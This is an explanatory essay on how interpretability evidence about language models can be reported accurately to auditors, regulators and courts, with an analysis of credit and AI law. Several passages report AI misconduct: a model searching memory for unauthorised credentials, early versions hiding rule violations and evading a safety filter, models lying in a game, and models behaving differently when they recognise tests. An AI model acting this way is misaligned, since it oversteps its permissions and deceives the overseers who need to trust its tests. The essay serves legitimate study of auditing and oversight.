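# Translating interpretability findings for auditors, regulators and other non-expert overseers

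## How a measurement inside a model becomes a sentence in a report

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The large language models behind chatbots learn their abilities from data, and the people who build them mostly do not know what computations training has produced. To try to find out, interpretability researchers record the numbers a model computes as it works, look for patterns in them, and change some of them to see how the model's behaviour changes. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a practical standard for success: people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or for some other useful purpose.

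Interpretability findings now reach readers outside the field. AI companies publish long safety reports, called system cards, with their major models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used interpretability methods in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Some readers have to act on these reports. An auditor may approve a system or require changes to it. A regulator may open an investigation, a court may assign liability for an injury, and a company's board may hold back a release. Here, "overseer" means any person or body that must judge an AI system without being an interpretability specialist. Most overseers could not repeat the measurements they read about.

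An accurate measurement inside a model can still lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. If she reads in a developer's file that "a deception feature was active" in a customer-service assistant, she might withhold approval because she thinks the model deceived its user. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) describes a similar case. It reports a "fraud/deception" feature, an internal signal that responded mostly to text about scams and false identities, but also often fired when someone asked the model to play a human character. In one of those conversations, the user wanted to practise customer-service scenarios for call-centre training, and neither the user nor the model was deceiving anyone.

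### What researchers can measure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation on its own supports only claims that don't answer an overseer's questions, such as "at layer 30, on the word *refund*, the model computed these 5,000 numbers."

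A probe is a simple classifier that uses the list to answer a question, such as whether a reply is honest. Researchers train it on activations from texts they have already sorted into two groups, such as honest and dishonest replies. The common version multiplies each number in the activation $a$ by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant $b$ to get the score $w \cdot a + b$. A high score counts as "dishonest". A typical claim would be "a probe separated honest from dishonest replies with 90 per cent accuracy on this test set."

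With a probe, the researcher picks the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder leaves the concepts open. It is a second network, which researchers train to re-express each activation as a mixture of a few entries from a very large dictionary and then to rebuild the original from that mixture. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

where $f$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is present, $\hat{a}$ is the rebuilt activation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many entries at once. Each entry is a feature. The autoencoder for Opus 4.5 had about 3 million of them. Nothing in that formula gives a feature a name. A person or another model looks at the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and writes a short label, which is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. The resulting claim looks like this: "a feature labelled *deception* fired on this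 sentence."

Probes and features come from watching a model run. In an intervention, researchers change something inside it. They may delete a component (ablation), or add a chosen direction to the activations so as to strengthen or weaken it (steering). In activation patching they run the model on two prompts, one clean and one corrupted, and copy a single activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of component $k$ as

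$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ from the clean run}) - F(\text{corrupted run})$$

where $F$ scores the behaviour of interest, for instance how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Interventions yield claims such as "weakening this direction cut the share of false replies from 40 to 25 per cent."

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hypothesise carries out some behaviour. A standard way to find one is to patch many components in turn and keep those with a large $\Delta_F$. An example of a circuit claim is "these twelve components look up the customer's name", though different analyses can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

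Finally, researchers can train a model to take an activation as input and write a description of it, called a natural-language readout. Anthropic calls its version of this model an activation verbalizer. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), one readout described a model's action as "cleanup to avoid detection". A readout is a second model's guess, but because it is written in prose, an overseer may mistake it for a transcript of the first model's thoughts. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may make up details, and gives weight to a concept only when the descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several tokens.

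### From numbers to prose

Turning an activation into a sentence that an auditor reads involves six choices: the inputs, the tool, the statistical cut-off, the label, the causal interpretation and the wording of the summary.

What a feature appears to detect depends on the inputs used to test it. The fraud/deception feature looks like a fraud detector on a collection of scam stories, but like something broader on roleplay. Researchers who tested it only on the scam stories would have had no reason to doubt the name. Findings can also depend on the version of the model tested. Anthropic trained the Opus 4.5 autoencoder on an early snapshot of the model, and ran its internal analyses of Mythos Preview on several early versions. If a summary leaves out the version, readers may assume that the finding describes the product on sale.

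The choice of tool can change the answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared sparse features, which are readable, with raw activations as inputs to classifiers that detect deception in Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. It found that the classifiers using features generally did about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly worse. The comparison covered a single layer, and features did help some classifiers in scenarios that put the model under pressure to cause harm. Two tools aimed at the same property may also disagree. When Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview had recognised a test as a test, its probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the readouts, so a report that included only one of the two would have read quite differently.

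Features vary in strength, so someone has to choose the threshold at which one counts as "active". For Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged a training transcript when a feature's highest value on it reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, so about one ordinary transcript in a hundred will be flagged for any given feature. If a pipeline tracked fifty features and they fired independently, which real features do not, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would be flagged for at least one. This is a sensible way to choose what to read next, and Anthropic used it that way. It discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was just reading about the concept or writing fiction, then had people review the most worrying of the rest. But if an auditor reads only that "a deception feature was active", with no mention of the threshold or the filtering, that description could apply to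 one per cent of the model's ordinary transcripts.

The label adds meaning that nobody measured. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), written for policymakers by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes researchers who labelled a feature "starts with the letter S" because it fired on *stream*, *send* and *stair*, then found that it very often failed to fire on *short*. Labels can also be too narrow. Anthropic's fraud/deception feature raised the probability of output words such as "fake", "false" and "disguise", which fits its name but would fit "assumed identity" about equally well. That label would cover both the scam texts and the call-centre roleplay, and an auditor who read "an assumed-identity feature was active" would probably not be concerned.

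Labels can fail in a worse way than in the Opus 4.5 case, where a "deception" feature fired without deception, because a model can also lie without such features firing. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a party game in which a player with a hidden role wins by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. In the Gemma model whose features the researchers inspected, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire during most of the lies, and only one, about secrecy, fired reliably. The samples were small, between 2 and 30 trials per model, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

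Suppose the auditor next reads that the assistant gave a false answer *because* the deception feature was active. Co-occurrence cannot support this causal claim, since the feature might be responding to the falsehood, or to something in the prompt that produced both. Researchers test such claims by strengthening or weakening the feature, and they may not be able to predict the effect from its label. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had no permission to use, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, in this case because the model did the task by ordinary means instead. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it.

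In the last step, the plain-language summary, most of the distortion comes from verbs. Anthropic reported that in a few rare cases early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule, internally represented the act as a violation, and then obscured it. Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in the final version. Transformer headlined its news story about these episodes *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The headline omits that the cases were rare and involved early versions, and it changes "internally represented" to "knows". The system card's account of another session is more careful than either phrase. In that session, the model looked for a way around a safety filter, and features for policy violation and secrecy activated. Anthropic interpreted them as tracking that the model was getting around a check, and saw no sign in them that the model thought this was wrong.

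In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing what each method can establish with what the wording suggests. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. One of their examples of the strongest wording is "This feature represents the concept of deception", which researchers often support only with a record of when the feature fires. The exact share is uncertain, since the main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, found a gap in 53.5 per cent of claims, but in 41.9 per cent when the grading was rerun automatically. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure measures loose vocabulary and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable. That is fair to the researchers, who can usually tell what a colleague means by "represents", but an auditor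 cannot.

### Five claims that sound alike

A report that describes a finding about the deception feature may make any of five claims: that a property is present in the model, that a component causes a behaviour, that something explains what the model did in one case, that the model will behave the same way in future, or that a property is absent. A correlation between a feature and some text is not enough on its own to establish any of these claims, for different reasons.

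Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence with a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association, which concerns whether A goes with B. The middle rung is intervention, which concerns whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns whether changing A would have changed B in a particular instance. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above.

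"The model has a representation of deception" needs more support than a probe that can pick out dishonest replies, though it sounds like the most modest of the five claims. Such a probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes those replies. That information may not concern deception, because the dishonest replies in the training set may also have been longer or more formal, or may have shared a topic. The model also may not use the information for anything. To show that a representation of deception is present in the sense an auditor cares about, and not just that something is decodable, researchers need test texts in which dishonesty doesn't coincide with these other features, and some evidence that the rest of the computation depends on what the probe found.

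A claim such as "the deception feature causes false answers" needs evidence from an intervention with a control. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.5, misbehaviour in its automated audits rose modestly. Suppressing randomly chosen features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the rise came from disturbing the model. Without that control, the whole rise would have looked like the effect of test recognition. Even a well-controlled result shows only that changing the component can change the behaviour. Other components may have the same effect, and this one may affect the behaviour for reasons its label does not capture. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which researchers patched the direction they believed carried a feature and got the expected change in behaviour, then got the same change by patching a direction at right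 angles to it. None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claims would hold. Lin and Liu chose the ten by hand, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

A judge or an accident investigator will usually want to know why the assistant told one particular customer something false, and an average over many prompts does not settle that. The investigator has to know what the model would have written to the same customer if the suspected feature had been inactive and everything else unchanged. Sometimes several methods support the same explanation. In one test, an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 received fake search results about a scandal at Anthropic and left them out of its answer to the user. Features for prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) and for "holding back one's true thoughts" fired.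 Anthropic then had the model write continuations of the transcript in other voices. These often treated the search results as a planted test, and 12 of 30 sampled analyses raised the possibility that the answer was uncooperative or deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised a prompt injection, and that this "may have been informing" the omission. The hedge is right because, although the two kinds of evidence agreed, neither was an experiment on that conversation with the features switched off.

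An auditor's decision nearly always depends on a prediction of how a product will behave later, but both the inputs and the model change. Probes that work on one collection of text often fail on another. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the causal effect of individual features often shifted during later training. A March result about the deception feature may not hold after the company updates the model in June, even if the feature is still there under the same name.

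A claim of absence is the hardest of the five to support. "We found no active deception features" is reassuring only if those features would have been active during deception, and in the Secret Agenda game they mostly were not. DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned deception-labelled features in a Llama model all the way down and all the way up, and the model kept lying about its role, although the same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas. A search also can't find a feature that the autoencoder never learned. Lin and Liu cite work showing that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. For a null result to be informative, researchers have to show how often their tool detects the property in models or conversations where they know it is present.

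### Who can look, and who needs to know

How much of this an outsider can check depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including the weights (the numbers that training sets), and lets them retrain it. Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access between grey and white. It lets auditors run any analysis they like through an interface, but they cannot copy the weights. They treat mechanistic interpretability as possible only with de facto or full white-box access. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers training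 data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An auditor with black-box access can rerun the call-centre conversation and see that the reply was harmless, but she cannot tell whether the deception feature fired. White-box access lets her record the activation, but it doesn't automatically give her the autoencoder, which is a separate network. If she trains her own, she may not find a matching feature. To judge the word "active", she also needs the calibration set and the example texts behind the label, which count as outside-the-box information.

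Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat information and time as separate from access to the model, and combine model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching phrase in the EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" |
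| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" |

The right-hand column is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the code, a European rulebook for general-purpose AI that asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Time can be the tightest limit. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

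Access determines what someone can check, but the explanation they need depends on who they are. FSI's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for financial supervisors, defines explainability as the extent to which a person can explain a model's output to a human. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* to fit the explanation to its audience, and lists the staff who must pass on a decision separately from the people it affects. Computer scientists draw a related distinction between local explanations, which account for a single decision, and global ones, which *Global vs Local Explanations* defines as letting someone follow the whole logic of the model. Mechanistic interpretability developed around global explanation. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish it from older work on why a model made one particular decision, and describe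 it as the study of how a model solves a general class of problems.

A customer who got a false answer about a refund needs a local explanation, one that covers her own case, and in some places she has a legal right to something like it. She wants to know what led to the answer and how to contest it, but she can rarely learn either from a feature activation. The regulator supervising her bank is concerned with the whole system, and her conversation is one data point. The regulator needs to know how often the feature fires across all of the assistant's traffic, how often a false answer accompanies it, and how many false answers occur without it.

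## What the law asks to have explained

The law on explaining automated decisions is most detailed for credit. If a bank refuses someone a loan, she has a right to reasons, and the bank's supervisor can examine the model that scored her. Under the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, the company that built the model will have to keep a technical file on it for the authorities. No rule that protects or informs these people requires mechanistic evidence, which comes from a model's internal computation rather than its outputs. Several do require the explanation to be true, and an internal finding could help show that it is.

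### The applicant's right to reasons

When a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that phrase's meaning.

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk, yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor,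 and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation does not meet that standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse a company from meeting it. For a profile like CK's, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

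By the same reasoning, a circuit diagram or a list of active features would fail. A natural-language readout would be intelligible, but it is a second model's guess and might not describe the procedure actually applied. This mattered in CK's case because the explanation she received did not match the refusal, and the court required the company to explain how it had reached the actual result. The court did not say how to establish that an explanation matches the procedure. The one form of explanation it suggested, varying the data to see whether the result changes, needs only black-box access.

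Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information from the applicant on that ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much she may see. The ruling also held that EU law rules out provisions like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge could therefore see details of a model that the applicant never sees. The Vienna court needed an expert's help with a scoring formula, and it would need that help even more with a set of activations.

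Many banks have an employee sign off a refusal. If the employee's judgement really affects the outcome, the GDPR right may not apply, although the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The AI Act partly fills this gap. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can ask for an explanation of an adverse decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The deployer, here the bank, must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank can describe that role, including who saw the score and what they did with it, without examining how the model works internally. BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must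 let people challenge the decision effectively. On that view, the bank would also have to explain why the score was low, which may require the developer's help.

Article 86 is probably in force already, though a bank could dispute this. In July 2026 the EU amended its Artificial Intelligence Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by the wording of Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, supports this reading because it treats any date the amendment does not specifically address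 as unchanged. A bank could reply that the article defining "high-risk" is also postponed, so no system yet counts as high-risk.

In the United States, the applicant's right is older and in some ways narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

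The commentary allows lenders that use scoring systems to choose the reasons by a simple method. The lender calculates the average score on each factor among applicants who only just passed, then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below that average. This suits a scorecard, which adds up the points for each factor. A neural network does not assign points to individual factors, so the lender has to estimate their contributions by some other method, and the accuracy of the notice depends on that estimate.

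The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US consumer-finance regulator, told lenders in a 2022 circular that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. Of all the texts on credit, this warning comes closest to requiring someone to test an explanation against the model. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau told lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample form when it did not reflect the real reason. Neither circular binds lenders or courts, and the bureau has been cutting back its guidance since 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

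### What a bank supervisor can ask for

A supervisor mostly wants to know whether the bank understands and controls its models. On 17 April 2026 the three US federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts: checking whether the model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and continuing to monitor it in use. Interpretability appears in the first part. When a bank cannot easily evaluate a model's theoretical construction, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical.

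The US bank guidance does not define those measures. For a credit model, bankers usually take them to be estimates of how much each input contributed to the score. The guidance covers other AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, on the ground that both are new and changing rapidly. Researchers have developed most methods for reading features and circuits on large language models. This means the guidance mentions interpretability only for the kinds of model on which those methods have been used least.

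The guidance is weak even within its scope. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. It announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

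The guidance's principle of "effective challenge" would suit internal evidence well. It means critical review by people who have the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A bank that buys its model may find this difficult, because the vendor may withhold the code, data and methodology. The guidance acknowledges this problem but states that the bank should still learn about the model's design and performance. The bank can test the model with applications of its own, but it cannot train a probe unless the vendor gives it access to the activations.

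Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, has broader rules. Its guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and has no exception for generative systems. It covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Like the US guidance, it lets each institution choose its interpretability method.

### The EU technical file

Of these rules, the AI Act comes closest to requiring a developer to explain how its model works. Before a company places a high-risk system on the market, it must write technical documentation that lets the authorities judge whether the system complies. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the contents. Point 2 includes the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main classification choices, what the developer designed the system to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

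The developer of a scorecard can answer all of this exactly. The developer of a neural network can accurately describe its architecture, training data and training objective, but may not know what the network learned to compute, and Annex IV does not clearly require that. The phrase "the relevance of the different parameters" can be read in two ways. If parameters are inputs such as income and existing debt, the developer can vary each one and record how the score changes. If they are the network's weights, there may be billions of them, and there is currently no method for describing the relevance of each in a form that an authority could use. Most developers will presumably choose the reading they can satisfy, and an authority would still have to decide whether it could test what they wrote.

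The Act also requires explanations for the bank that uses the system. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any capability of the system to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so a developer whose system has no such capability has nothing to describe. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the statute.

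Article 14(4)(c) requires the developer to enable the people who oversee the system in use to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. The word "correctly" suggests a standard of accuracy, but the article contains no test of fidelity, meaning whether a tool's explanation matches what the model computed. Article 15 does require the developer to declare the accuracy of the system's predictions, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions. A loan officer would therefore know how accurate the scores had been in testing, but could receive a chart of reasons for each score with no error rate attached.

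The file on a credit-scoring system may have few outside readers. The developer checks its own documentation against the Act's requirements, under a procedure called internal control, and national authorities can ask to see the results. A notified body, an organisation authorised to certify products, may assess some other systems, including certain biometric ones. It can demand more evidence and run its own tests, but it can access the trained model and its relevant parameters only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

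### General-purpose models

The bank's supplier may have built its scoring tool on a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind Claude or ChatGPT. Under separate rules in the Act, the companies that make these models must document the architecture, number of parameters, training data and what they designed the model to optimise for. Article 55 also requires makers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model fail. The documentation must give the evaluation results and explain how the company identified the limitations of its methods. A company could include internal analysis of the model, but it could also report only behavioural tests.

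A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may use other appropriate methods. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the code's chapter on safety and security (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what the chapter's appendices provide for outsiders. A company that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk, unless it can show that the model is comparably safe to another model or it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. It must also give the evaluators adequate access. Examples include access to activations, gradients (which measure how small changes in a model's numbers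 would affect a result), and versions of the model with the fewest safety restrictions.

This is the most direct reference to model internals in any of these rules, but it concerns access to the material, not what anyone must conclude from it. An evaluator could receive the activations, run only behavioural tests, and still satisfy the provision. Because activations appear only as an example, a company could also argue that another form of access was adequate for the evaluation.

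California relies mainly on publication. Its statute SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, those trained with exceptional amounts of computing power, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators, but they choose the evidence. Developers must also report to the state if a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This provision comes close to describing an internal property, but it depends on what the model does, so a deception feature that was active without any such conduct would not be a reportable incident.

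SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published "we found no deception in the model" after a search that could not have detected deception might have to rely on that exception. A developer can be liable for how it describes interpretability evidence, even though the statute does not require any.

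### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model that reads a year of each applicant's account statements and gives the applicant a score between 0 and 1. The bank lends at 0.60 or above, and one applicant scores 0.54. The developer looks at the model's activations on the applicant's file and finds that a feature labelled "gambling" is active on her regular payments to a newsagent. When the developer switches the feature off and runs the model again, the applicant's score rises to 0.63.

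Sending her that finding as it stands would probably not satisfy EU law. A feature number means nothing to her, and telling her "the model thinks you gamble" would present a label as a fact. The bank can explain the refusal without the feature by deleting the newsagent payments from her statements and running the model again. If the score now passes 0.60, the bank can tell her that she would have passed without those payments. This is closer to what the Court of Justice suggested, because it changes her data rather than the model's internal state.

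The internal finding does add a possible reason why the payments counted. If the model treated the newsagent as a betting shop, she can show the bank what she bought there. The bank should first check this explanation, for example by changing the shop's name in the statements to a grocer's and then to a bookmaker's. That check needs only black-box access, but without the feature the bank might not have thought to run it.

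In the United States, the notice would have to give her the principal reasons, and the newsagent payments might not be among them. If removing her credit-card debt raised the score to 0.75 and removing the newsagent payments raised it only to 0.62, there would be more reason to list the debt first. The lender would not have to tell her that the model had apparently treated the payments as gambling, even if that was a mistake.

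A bank supervisor would want to know how often the mistake happens. If the bank checked 20,000 refusals and found that misread shops led to 3 per cent of them, it may have wrongly turned away 600 people. An error that common is relevant to whether the model's design is sound. The bank would then want to compare the scores with repayment, but it has no repayment records for people it refused, so it would have to look at borrowers who had similar payments misread and still scored high enough to get a loan. The US guidance does not cover generative models, and it does not say whether a language model that outputs only a score counts as one. In Canada, E-23 will apply in either case from May 2027.

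The EU technical file would have to cover foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to fundamental rights, including discrimination. The developer would also have to warn the bank about known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to such risks. The file would not have to mention the feature, its label or the experiment that switched it off. But once the developer knows that its model confuses newsagents with betting shops, the error arguably belongs in both the file and the warning, especially if it affects some groups of customers more than others. A developer that had never looked inside the model might not know about the error and could leave it out, unless an authority decided that ordinary testing should have revealed it.

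## The case that internal evidence is necessary

Ordinary testing could have caught the newsagent error, because the scoring model makes it whether or not anyone is checking. Other flaws might appear only when a system is not being checked. Suppose a customer-service assistant learned in training to talk customers out of valid refund claims, and can usually tell a test from a real customer. In tests it grants every valid refund. An honest assistant does the same, so an auditor who reads test transcripts from both cannot tell which is which.

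Some researchers conclude that overseers need evidence from inside the model, at least for absence claims such as "this model has no hidden objective". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim that a model lacks a property has to hold in real use as well as in tests.
2. A model with the property may recognise a test and suppress every sign of the property while the test lasts.
3. That model then leaves the same test record as a model without the property.
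4. A clean test record therefore cannot establish that the property is absent.
5. Before release, only the model's internal computation could reveal the difference.
6. Absence claims therefore need internal evidence.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the first four steps. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about what a model is really like, for example "honest" and "honest only in tests". Behavioural tests cannot separate them if

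$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

for every set of results $D$ that the tests could produce. This can happen when the evaluator runs a finite number of tests and sees only behaviour, the model can detect some signal correlated with testing, and it is flexible enough to act on that signal. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. So such models can exist, though this doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

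Mahran (2026) gives a related result about abilities in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. A model that can tell two inputs apart can always answer as if it couldn't, but a model that can't tell them apart has no way to fake the ability. Tests can therefore prove that a model draws a distinction, but they can prove that it doesn't only if the model answers as well as it can.

### How well the premises hold up

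Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, supports the second premise. There is strong evidence that models recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's natural-language readouts, which suggested that models believed they were being tested on about 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Over the same two versions, the share of interactions in which the model mentioned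 testing unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent.

The premise also requires the model to behave differently once it recognises the test, and the evidence for this is mixed. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert behaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test and fell when they added such reasoning. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open-weight models in which adding or removing this reasoning had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

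The strict form of the argument requires that a deployed model suppress every sign of a bad property, and nobody has shown that one does. If some signs can still appear, passing a set of tests is weak evidence that the property is absent. Suppose honest models always pass the tests and models with a hidden objective pass 60 per cent of the time. An auditor who initially put the chance of a hidden objective at 10 per cent should lower it to about 6 per cent after a pass.

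A safety claim can be false even when a model only partly suppresses a behaviour during tests. In a made-up example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the developer claims that it schemes less than 10 per cent of the time in use. If recognising tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent. A claim that the model can scheme still holds, because it schemed in some tests. An estimate of how often it schemes becomes less reliable, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false even though the test results met the limit.

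The fifth premise, that only internal computation could reveal the difference, is the weakest. Training data, which is neither test behaviour nor mechanistic evidence, might show where the refund assistant picked up its habit. Mahran proves that an extra monitor adds something only if it distinguishes two situations that the existing monitors do not. Internal evidence may well do that, but training records may too. The argument therefore shows that test records alone are not enough for absence claims and that internal evidence is a leading candidate to fill the gap, but not that internal evidence is necessary.

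### From access to the audit gap

Calls for inside access predate most of this evidence. Casper and colleagues made the standard argument for it in 2024, starting from a simpler problem than evaluation awareness. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testing a finite set of them can't guarantee anything about the rest without further assumptions. Black-box tests can show that a failure exists by producing it, but if they don't produce it, the auditor can't be sure whether the failure is absent or the tests missed it.

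Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor wants to know whether a model will slant its answers once a user says that he is conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can only collect answers and look for a slant. With white-box access, she can also test whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can, she has stronger evidence that the model won't slant its answers in this way. I wouldn't expect this result from a capable chatbot, since a model that can repeat what the user said about himself must carry the information somewhere. Even if a classifier can recover the user's politics, the model may not pander to them.

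Casper and colleagues also warned that a black-box audit, which is limited to queries, can give regulators unjustified confidence in a system, and that such audits may be hard to replace once they become customary. They describe white-box and thorough outside-the-box access as "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply this argument to laws and policies. They accept behavioural tests for many purposes, including measuring bias and showing that a model has an ability, but object to using them to support claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence does not support the claim.

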